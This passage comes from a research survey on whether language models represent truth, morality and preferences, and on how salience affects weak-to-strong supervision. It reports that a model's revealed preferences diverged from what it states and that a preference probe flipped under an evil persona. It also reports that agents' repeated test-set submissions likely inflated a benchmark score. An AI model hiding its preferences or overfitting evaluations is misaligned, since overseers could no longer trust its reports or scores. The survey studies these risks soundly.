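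*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a milder version of the same problem, in which probes trained on simple statements transfer better to statements with "and" than to statements with "or". Poulis and colleagues tested only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and did not check whether those models could do the counting or the sums. If a model can't work out whether a statement is true, it can't represent the answer. More capable models will presumably represent the truth of harder statements, but these results give no reason to expect them to use the same direction as for easy ones.

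### Why a text predictor would track truth at all

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, a page that has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. If so, tracking whether the text so far is true would help a model predict the rest.

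They tested the idea on a one-layer transformer with sequences such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a fraction ρ of the sequences both capitals were correct, and in the rest both were random. When there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of sequence it is in saves the model, on its last prediction, an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

Whether a sequence is true carries one bit of information when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. A truth direction appeared even at 99%. The model had memorized the capitals within about 1,000 training batches, but true and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500.

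After "France, Paris", the network retrieves the capital it has stored for France and subtracts the one it has just read. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalization step then rescales every vector to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. This makes the next prediction more confident after a match.

Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. The probability it assigned to the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones, and steering toward "true" tended to raise it. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a set of news articles, events labeled "certainly false" appeared together about twice as often as chance predicts, but that label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, and an accurate article can contain many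 such events.

In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject in the training data. If most sequences paired Australia with Sydney, the network would group Sydney with the true attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues have therefore explained how a model could learn to represent whether a statement agrees with most of its training text. For cities and capitals, that is nearly the same as whether the statement is true.

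### True, widely believed, or merely likely

The easiest rival to test is that probes pick up how likely a piece of text is. Negated statements pull the two apart, because after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B considers "France" the most probable country. Across two sets of negated statements, truth and probability had correlations of −0.63 and −0.89. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text and found that they did worse than chance on such sets, while truth probes did well. Truth probes are therefore not just measuring the likelihood of the words. (Oddly, steering with the likelihood direction still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this fully, but they ran the test on the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood almost coincide.)

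A subtler rival is the answer that the model itself favors. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, define an answer's "basin" as all the continuations that amount to giving that answer, and its mass as their total probability. They argue that probes for correctness, safety and social bias actually read this mass. Their experiments used four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families and mostly multiple-choice questions:

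- They trained correctness probes on questions where the model strongly favored the right answer, or on questions where it strongly favored a wrong one. The right answer was the positive example in both cases. On the same new questions, the first kind of probe beat a baseline that picks the answer with the most probable wording, and the second kind fell below it, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.
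- They trained other probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one the model favored. In Qwen2.5-7B these probes then chose the right answer to 78% of new science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline.
- They built a steering vector to favor correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. On questions where the model already leaned toward a wrong answer, it favored the wrong answer more.

This is strong evidence that such probes don't detect correctness itself. They probably couldn't, since a model that confidently prefers a wrong answer usually has no better one stored elsewhere. For weak-to-strong methods, it matters whether the model favors an answer as its best estimate of the facts or of what someone would write next. Yu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with both explanations.

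Common belief is harder to separate from truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate the two, because they chose uncontroversial statements. Sturgeon and colleagues come closer by using historical falsehoods, only some of which people once believed. They trained a probe to distinguish the believed falsehoods from the others, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This appears to be the ordinary cosine, which Ying and colleagues found unreliable. But the scores support the same conclusion, because falsehoods that people of the period believed scored close to falsehoods on the same topics that they would have rejected. The truth direction therefore does not track whether anyone has ever believed a statement. It could still track what educated people believe now, since they also reject historical falsehoods such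 as the luminiferous aether.

Present-day misconceptions are a better test, and TruthfulQA, one of Haller and colleagues' four question sets, consists largely of them. Before any alteration, their probe separated right from wrong answers on all four sets with an AUROC of at least 0.75. But the probe was trained on labeled answers from the same set, so it could have learned to recognize popular misconceptions. Experts have also debunked these misconceptions in print, so a representation of "what an expert would say" would also give the right answers.

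Researchers can also create text that conflicts with the truth. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that present a false fact as true, and truth probes then tended to score the false fact as true. The paper notes that some of this may be probe error, since in some formats the probes scored the false facts high even before fine-tuning. If the result holds up, the probes' direction tracks the claims in the model's training text, as Ravfogel and colleagues' account predicts. However, a person who had read only those documents would be misled in the same way and would still have a concept of truth.

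### Questions nobody can check

The existence premise requires the model to represent a distinction that agrees with the intended task on cases people can settle. The evidence for such a distinction is good for short factual statements. Several groups have found one in several families of models, it carries over to new topics, and at least some versions of it affect what a model outputs. The evidence is weak for statements that take a few steps to verify, and judging whether a long program is safe takes far more. The models in these experiments are also small by the standards of late 2026, so failures on counting and arithmetic are weak evidence about what the strongest models represent.

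None of this shows what a probe would track on questions beyond human reach. Researchers need labels to train a probe, and they need cases where truth and its alternatives give different answers to check whether it has learned truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe fitted only on cases where the true answer and the prescribed answer were the same. The probe could not tell the two apart, and ordinary validation did not reveal this. Adding labeled examples where they differ fixed the problem completely. To separate "true" from "what a well-informed person would say", researchers would need statements that informed people get wrong, labeled by someone who knows better.

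The usual ways of cleaning the data remove these cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes tests that discard every question where the assistant's normal answer disagrees with the accepted one. This is sensible when the aim is to catch a model contradicting what it represents as true, but it leaves no question on which the model might be right and the answer key wrong. A partial remedy would be to probe a model on questions that were open when its training ended and have since been settled, especially those where most experts had guessed wrong.

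A probe scores every statement, even if the model does not represent it as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that two-way probes force contested claims, and claims about things absent from the training data, into "true" or "false". Many claims that no human can check will fall into these groups. A confident score on one of them could mean that the model has learned whether the claim is true, or only that the claim resembles others that were true.

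## Whether language models represent morality and preference

Anyone can look up whether a simple factual label is correct, such as whether Paris is in France, but a moral label can usually be checked only against other people's opinions. Leike hoped that models could supply the moral understanding, so that labels would only have to identify it. But a model trained on human writing has learned several concepts that moral labels could identify.

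### Four targets for the same labels

Suppose annotators mark actions as acceptable or unacceptable, and developers train a strong model on these labels. A probe or a student that agrees with the annotators could be tracking any of four things:

- What is right. Public opinion is then itself a weak supervisor, and a good student would depart from it wherever most people are mistaken. Nobody has an answer key for those cases.
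- What most people call right. A large survey can supply the ground truth. One annotator's labels contain errors, but developers can remove many of them by asking more people.
- What raters would prefer. The labels are correct by definition, apart from slips, so a perfect student would reproduce the raters' taste for flattery along with everything else. This was the target in Burns and colleagues' reward modeling task. Its ground truth was the rater's choice, so even a PGR of 1 would have shown only that the student could predict raters.
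- What the model itself tends to choose. No human label defines this target. A model that developers have already trained to be harmless will mostly choose acceptable actions, so the labels could tie its answers to its own inclinations, including bad ones that the labels never exposed.

Morality, public opinion, rater preferences and model preferences all count against smothering a baby, but they can differ on eating meat. Eating meat could be wrong even though most people approve of it. A rater might prefer whichever response avoids a lecture, and a model might pick the vegetarian recipe when offered two recipes.

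### A moral direction in BERT

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a moral direction in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and found the first principal component of BERT's representations of these questions, which is the direction along which the representations varied most. Any other phrase's moral score is its position along this direction, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

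These scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students, and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online. The table gives some of the scores. A human score of 1 means everyone said yes, and −1 means everyone said no.

| Should I ... | BERT | Students | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| kill time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| help old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
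| eat meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| have a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

BERT's direction depends on more than the verb, because it separates killing time from killing people. But the researchers supplied part of the concept by choosing verbs that earlier work had found to be clearly good, clearly bad or neutral. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation with human answers was moderate at best.

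The example of eating meat shows that such a score is weak evidence of what is right. BERT's score could be wrong about public opinion or ahead of it, but it more likely reflects word associations. When Schramowski and colleagues had BERT complete "Eating meat is a ... behaviour", its first choice was "dangerous", and it gave the same answer for helping old people. The two groups of people also disagree with each other, so "what most people call right" depends on which people are asked. Schramowski and colleagues write that such models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong".

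### Probes on the ETHICS benchmark

Much of the later evidence comes from ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 short scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, wellbeing and commonsense morality. The wellbeing part is labeled "utilitarianism", but according to *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), it only tests whether a model can tell which of two scenarios people find more pleasant.

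Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether models represent how pleasant a scenario is without being trained to. They took the first principal component of an OpenAI embedding model's representations of benchmark scenarios, and used labels only to determine which end was pleasant and where to set the threshold. This method picked the more pleasant scenario 73.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large fine-tuned on the whole training set. Pleasantness therefore seems to be prominent in the embedding model's representations, at least for text chosen to vary in pleasantness. But the annotators ranked scenarios from the point of view of a typical person in the United States, and the benchmark's makers dropped sets on which the annotators substantially disagreed, so accuracy measures how well a model matches uncontroversial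 judgments of what a typical American would find pleasant.

If a model had a single moral concept, a probe trained on one part of the ETHICS benchmark should work on the others. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, found that probes only sometimes transfer this way. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained and tested on the same part reached 95% on virtue and 84% on utilitarianism. A probe trained on duties got 67% on virtue. One trained on commonsense morality got 51% on justice, no better than guessing, but still assigned high confidence to its answers.

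Xu and colleagues take the probes' poor transfer between parts of ETHICS as evidence that models keep several moral theories partly separate. Their follow-up tests make this hard to accept. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' answers correlated little with their original ones. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model picked option A or option B, but did not make its moral judgments more accurate. Each part of ETHICS has its own sentence templates, so the probes could have learned those templates, and the poor transfer might only mean that the templates differ.

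### Moral, or just good and bad

A more careful experiment suggests that models use much the same internal mechanisms for moral judgments as for other judgments of good and bad. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, and others differed by another standard, such as prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. A third group described things being better or worse without involving anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the categories checked the pairs, and 227 remained.

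The researchers studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced each head's output on the worse phrase with its output on the better one and measured how much the model's verdict changed. In each model, ten heads that mattered for moral verdicts mattered about as much for verdicts by the other standards. The ratio between the heads' shares of the total effect on the two kinds of verdict was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Without that word, the heads contributed as much to verdicts about winning or losing a raffle as to verdicts about imprudence or rudeness.

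Removing these heads took away 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios, while removing ten random heads took away 1% to 3%. So models rely on an internal representation of good and bad when they judge conduct, but it is not specifically moral. Labels on everyday cases could easily select this representation, since most wrong acts are also bad for somebody. It might then fail on a case like a broken promise that leaves everyone better off.

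The models also represent which standard is at stake. When Liga and colleagues asked what a pair was "a matter of", the models favored the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time. Removing a direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts in seven of the eight models tested, though only by 2% to 11%. Many of the features the researchers had identified as moral turned out to respond to the word "morally", and were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a real moral question.

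A similar confusion between topic and verdict affects studies of moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each concern in three small base models. The six probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the models apparently represent the six concerns as related but distinct. But the probes were trained to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so a loyalty probe could respond the same way to a sentence about betraying a friend and one about standing by him.

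Language models may not fully separate what is good from what is true. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one dominant axis that represents both how good something is and whether the model accepts a factual claim. This would help explain why Ying and colleagues' truth probes transferred well between facts and ethical judgments. If so, the label "acceptable" might select a concept as broad as approval.

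### Across languages and models

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in six languages. The models' moral judgments changed substantially with the language, whereas a concept of what is right should give the same verdict in Hindi as in English. The models also generally did best in English, even when the correct answers came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of the language in question. A good model of local opinion should match Chinese speakers best when the question is in Chinese. The moral principles behind the judgments changed much less. These results are mostly evidence about the models' answers, not their activations, and some of the inconsistency may come from a weaker command of the other languages.

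Moral probes also transfer poorly between models. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for ethical frameworks did 32.5% to 47.6% worse when researchers moved them between a Llama and a Qwen model. Different models can represent the same concept in different ways, so the drop is only weak evidence that their concepts differ.

### What models choose

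Researchers can measure what a model tends to choose without deciding what is right. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ², so that the chance of choosing x over y is

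P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. If x has a mean 1 higher than the alternative's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits the choices, the more the model behaves as if it had a single ranking of outcomes.

The fit improved with scale. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations, and in larger models the probes explained choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Larger models also had utilities more similar to one another's, which the researchers attribute to shared pretraining data.

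Models' choices can be far from what most people would call right. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The paper notes that the same model may deny these preferences if asked directly. Similarly, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than their stated preferences do.

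Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that almost any set of choices will fit some utility function, and that a real preference should extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model passes on a statement if improving the outcome never makes the model less likely to choose that outcome over the statement. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The rate did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. Reasoning before answering raised all three scores.

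This test is demanding because a single dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. If dips were independent, about an 8% chance of one at each of the six steps would produce the average result. The choices still followed a rising trend closely, and when models directly compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97% of the time. So the models seem to have preferences, though rough ones. Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence comes with scale looks weaker.

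### A preference direction that changes with the role

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences inside two chat models. They had the models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, used the choices to fit a utility to each task, and trained a linear probe to predict it. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe also did better than one trained on a separate text-embedding model, so it was using more than the content of the tasks.

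In Gemma, adding the direction to the words describing one task and subtracting it from the words describing the other almost completely controlled which task the model chose. Depending on the sign, it chose the first task about 1% or about 99% of the time. The same technique had no comparable effect in Qwen.

The result most relevant to weak labels comes from prompting Gemma to play an evil character. Under the default assistant persona, the probe scored harmless responses above harmful ones on the same topics by 4.52 on average, but under the evil persona it scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15. The direction therefore represents something closer to what the current character would choose. It can't represent what is right, because that does not change when a model plays a villain.

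As long as the model plays a harmless assistant, "acceptable" labels will fit this direction quite well. A student that learned to report this direction could look excellent in testing but endorse harmful acts when its role changes. The risk may be different for base models, which have no default assistant character. The labels could even help establish a character, such as a conscientious annotator.

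### Moral judgments from base models without human labels

Base models can produce moral judgments that agree with people's without human labels to guide them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied Internal Coherence Maximization to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. This method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others.

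The method's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model on 2,024 questions from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments by crowdworkers. Asking Llama-3.1-8B directly gave results barely above chance. The method's labels were also more accurate than those from chat versions of the models, and at least as accurate as those from models fine-tuned on human labels.

Results on 4,096 ETHICS items were more uneven. Compared with asking the base model directly, accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 65% to 86% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% in Mistral. On utilitarian items it rose only from 52% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 49% to 60% in Mistral, and from 76% to 82% in the 70B model. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller utilitarian gains to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. This explanation is doubtful because the items ask which of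 two experiences is more pleasant. In one example, the speaker plays hide and seek with a younger brother, who either giggles each time or gets tired enough to nap without whining. The correct answer seems to depend mostly on the annotators' taste.

The third test combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay". A model failed a statement if it did not affirm the right. The base models failed on 12.0% of statements, chat models on 9.9%, and the new method on 4.1%. The new method helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. All the models did much better when the statement said people "should have" the right. Some of the original failures may therefore have been accurate answers to a factual question, since many people do not have these rights in practice.

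This is good evidence for the existence premise if the target is what most people call right. Base models evidently have that information and don't need human labels to learn it. All three benchmarks measure agreement with people or with a declaration that people wrote, so the results can't show that the models represent what is right where people are wrong.

### Knowing the convention

Sturgeon and colleagues used refuted historical beliefs to separate truth from popular belief, but moral questions have no agreed equivalent. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, so a probe that scores slavery as wrong also matches current opinion. For moral questions still in dispute, nobody has a measurement independent of opinion that could settle them.

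Disagreement among annotators causes a second problem. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that a classifier predicts individual annotators' moral labels better when it learns each annotator's perspective. Disagreement is therefore partly a pattern that a capable student could learn. Using the majority label removes this pattern but makes the majority's judgment the standard.

Looking for the most coherent set of answers still requires this choice, because a base model can represent many coherent moralities and coherence alone doesn't determine which one to use. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses the same method as Alizadeh and colleagues to infer the values of different personas, on the grounds that each persona's views on one issue constrain its views on others.

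Models also do worst where people disagree. Religion and personal freedom were the weakest categories in Ajayi and colleagues' tests, and religion was among the categories where Alizadeh and colleagues' method helped least. We would expect this pattern if models mainly represent opinion, because the training text contains conflicting opinions on these subjects. A model with a real but imperfect moral concept might also show it, since people tend to disagree most about hard questions.

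A partial test would be to vary whether people in a prompt approve of an act while keeping the act the same. Developmental psychologists distinguish moral rules from conventions partly by whether an authority can suspend them. If everyone at a school approves of eating with one's hands, a probe for what is right should classify this as acceptable there, but if everyone approves of tormenting a new pupil, the probe should still classify that as wrong. A probe that follows local approval in both cases has found a representation of opinion. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that the probe has found a concept of what is right, because people have written at length that cruelty is wrong even when everyone approves, so a representation of what people generally say would pass too.

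A better test would use cases where people change their minds once they understand the details. The match premise requires the answers people would endorse if they fully understood the case, and researchers can approximate those without settling whether there are moral facts. They could show one group a case with an important consequence buried in technical detail, and another group the same case with the consequence explained. The first group would supply the weak supervisor's labels, and the second would supply the ground truth. If the student had learned only moral opinion about cases like these, its answers would match the first group's. If they matched the second group's without the student having seen the explanation, it would be using the labels to identify something better than the labelers' own verdicts.

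## Salience: how readily a model brings the right concept to a task

A model could represent both what is right and what most people call right, and in everyday cases moral labels would fit both concepts about equally well. Which one the model learns to report then depends largely on salience, meaning how readily it applies each concept to the task. Burns and colleagues use salience to explain when weak-to-strong generalization might be feasible, but they leave its definition as an open question. Researchers still haven't agreed on a definition and instead use several measures, which can produce different results for the same model.

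### Four measures

| Measure | What researchers do | Sign of high salience |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Describe the task to the pretrained model, with few or no examples | It already gets most answers right |
| Linear probe | Train a probe on the model's activations, using correct labels | The probe does about as well as full fine-tuning |
| Amount of change | Fine-tune on few examples, or adjust few parameters | A small change is enough |
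| Mutual predictability | Have the model predict each label from all the others | It predicts them confidently |

Burns and colleagues used prompting and linear probes to study how salient a concept is to a model. They also suggested measuring how much developers must change the model to elicit the concept, since a concept that is natural to the model should require little change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny part of a large model, recovered 95%.

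Researchers can also count how much information the model absorbs from its training labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define the excess description length as

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training label just before it trains on that label, and L is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The loss on a yes-or-no question is 1 bit for a coin-flip guess and close to 0 for a confident correct answer. Suppose two models start out guessing and both end with a loss of 0.2 bits. If one model's loss drops straight from 1 to 0.2 after 5 examples, its EDL is 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4 bits. If the other needs 5,000 examples to make the same drop, its EDL is 4,000 bits. Prompting the models before training would not have distinguished them, because both were guessing.

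*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to several families of models and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. However, a low EDL is a sign of salience only if the model also improves. Random labels also give an EDL near zero, because they contain nothing that generalizes. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, not only on the model.

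Mutual predictability comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, who introduced the coherence method that Alizadeh and colleagues later applied to moral questions. For examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples)

If a model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other 99, the score is about −10.5. If the probability is 0.6, the score is about −51. The higher score suggests that the labels follow a single concept the model recognizes.

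Researchers can easily use this score to compare rival concepts by labeling the same examples according to each concept and seeing which set of labels scores higher. They usually report the other measures only for the intended task, but they also need the results for its rivals. If the intended concept takes 10 bits to elicit and imitation of the supervisor takes 5, the student may learn to imitate the supervisor instead. Researchers could also make this comparison with EDL, by training one copy of the student on correct labels and another on the supervisor's.

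### How the measures disagree

Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested base versions of Llama 3 on common misconceptions and on whether solutions to math problems were correct. Even with a highly optimized prompt, the models often did no better than guessing. But after fine-tuning on labels chosen mainly for mutual predictability, they reached 90.9% on misconceptions and 77.0% on math, compared with 92.0% and 78.1% after fine-tuning on correct labels. Prompting would have suggested that these concepts were barely salient, while mutual predictability suggested that they were highly salient. (The method did fail on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.)

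Probes and prompts can also give different results. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports that a linear probe finds information about how prominent each word in an utterance is, but the same model does not report this information when prompted. The paper cautions that this does not show that the model has a concept of prominence or can use it when generating text. It also notes that a probe's labeled examples only help researchers read what the model already encodes, whereas the model itself has to use the labeled examples in a prompt.

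Such disagreements have ordinary causes. A base model may treat a question as the start of a quiz full of wrong answers, and so fail the prompting test even if it has the concept. A little fine-tuning may partly correct the format of the model's answers, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from learning a new capability. A probe avoids both problems, but it can find a distinction that the model would never apply to the task on its own.

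The amount of change seems the most relevant measure for weak-to-strong training, because fine-tuning has to make that change. It is also the hardest to apply to the intended task, because doing so requires correct labels.

### OpenAI's experiments in 2023

Burns and colleagues ran three experiments on salience. In the first, they prompted models on seven language tasks, with either no examples or five correctly labeled ones. Most of the models did poorly, but accuracy rose sharply with size, and in the largest models, prompting with five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. Five yes-or-no labels contain at most five bits of information. Together with a short description of the task, they can't have taught the model much about ethics or science, so the knowledge must have come mostly from pretraining.

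The researchers then replaced the five correct labels with a weak supervisor's labels. Accuracy fell, but the largest students still did as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels in the naive way, or better. (Fine-tuning with an added loss that rewards confident disagreement with the supervisor generally did better still.)

The researchers next tried to increase salience in reward modeling, where naive fine-tuning had recovered only about 10% of the gap. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the ChatGPT comparison data, without showing it which responses people preferred. Earlier work had found that a language model trained on online reviews comes to represent sentiment prominently, and they hoped the student would similarly come to represent response quality. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points,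 even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. Adding early stopping at the best point, which requires ground-truth labels to identify, brought PGR to about 30–40%.

The text included the responses that raters ranked worst, so it should not have revealed their preferences. But Burns and colleagues point out that some of the responses came from people or stronger models. The student may have learned from them what good responses look like. If so, the extra training taught it something as well as making an existing concept more salient. Using only responses from weaker models would have helped separate the two effects.

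The last experiment measured how training on weak labels changes the student's representations. On the original model, linear probes trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning on those labels reached 82%. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels first and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers.

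Weak labels can therefore make the right concept easier to read while the model's answers still reflect some of the supervisor's errors. In terms of the four premises, salience improved more than selection did. It is less clear how much of this improvement came from a change in what the model represents, because the probes read only the final layer, which a base model uses to predict the next word. Fine-tuning might only have carried forward a distinction that was already easy to read in earlier layers.

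### Salience during pretraining

If salience comes from pretraining, it should be missing early in pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different points in pretraining. Models with about a billion parameters supervised these copies on judging which responses were more helpful or more harmless. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Later ones did, and their accuracy eventually leveled off.

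Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on each copy. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well students trained with weak supervision performed (R² ≈ 0.90), and it predicted their performance better than pretraining loss did.

This is good evidence that the effect depends on pretraining, but weaker evidence about which measure of salience to trust. The students in this study were linear classifiers on top of a frozen network. If a linear probe can't learn to detect harmlessness from correct labels, a linear student is unlikely to learn it from flawed ones, so probe and student accuracy were bound to rise together to some extent. Students with all their weights fine-tuned might depend less on how well a linear probe can detect the concept.

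### Answers the model may already have read

The concepts in all of these language experiments may be salient only because the models were pretrained on people's answers to similar questions. Such answers would not exist for superhuman knowledge. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. They conjecture that it improves prompting results more than fine-tuning results, since prompting should work best on text that resembles the pretraining data. If so, prompting is the measure of salience most likely to be misleading about future models.

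The AlexNet experiment was meant to remove this leakage. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. The students were linear probes on two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. The researchers tested the probes on another 10,000 photographs.

| Pretrained network | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
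| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students outperformed AlexNet, so a concept can become salient without labels because it helps to organize the data. The more capable network produced the more accurate student but recovered a smaller share of its gap, as in chess. This is at most weak evidence of a trend, because there were only two networks and they trained for different numbers of passes through the data.

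The experiment does not settle the worry about superhuman knowledge, because people can easily name what is in most of these photographs. The students had never seen the answers, but people had chosen the categories because they find them natural.

### Nine agents look for better methods

By 2026 there was much stronger evidence that students can use their own latent concepts. In the automated study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from a smaller model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test data also included two other benchmarks.

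Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents needed five more days and about $18,000 to reach 0.97. They never had direct access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. The test set therefore also served as a validation set, so 0.97 probably overstates what the winning method would achieve on fresh data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding when researchers applied it to those tasks.

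Several of the agents' methods use the student's own representations to decide which weak labels to trust. One of them, EM Posterior (PGR 0.78), uses the student's answers to prompts:

1. Prompt the untrained student to choose between responses A and B, using several wordings and both orders. Record the margin each time, which is the log-probability of A minus that of B.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of example, given its confidence, the size and stability of the margins, and whether the two models agree.
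3. Combine the supervisor's label with the student's margins by Bayes' rule.
4. Fine-tune the student on the resulting labels, use its new predictions to update the estimates, and repeat.

Suppose the supervisor prefers B and is right about such pairs 70% of the time. If the student's margins give A an 80% chance of being better, Bayes' rule gives (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63, so the corrected label favors A. If the margins give A only a 52% chance, the corrected probability for A is 0.32, and the label still favors B. The method can therefore correct the supervisor only where the student already has a fairly definite preference.

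Another method, Overlap Density (PGR 0.75), uses the student's activations instead. It gives a weak label a higher score if a linear probe can predict it from the other examples and if nearby examples in activation space have the same label. It also favors examples in crowded regions and those on which the supervisor is moderately confident. The student then trains on the highest-scoring half of the examples. This should remove scattered mistakes, but if the supervisor mislabels a whole cluster of similar examples, those labels will agree with each other and the method will tend to keep them.

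The study also offers some evidence that salience determines where a method works. The second method the researchers tried on other tasks scored 0.75 on math but worsened results on coding. It relied heavily on the student's answers to prompts without examples, which were much weaker on coding.

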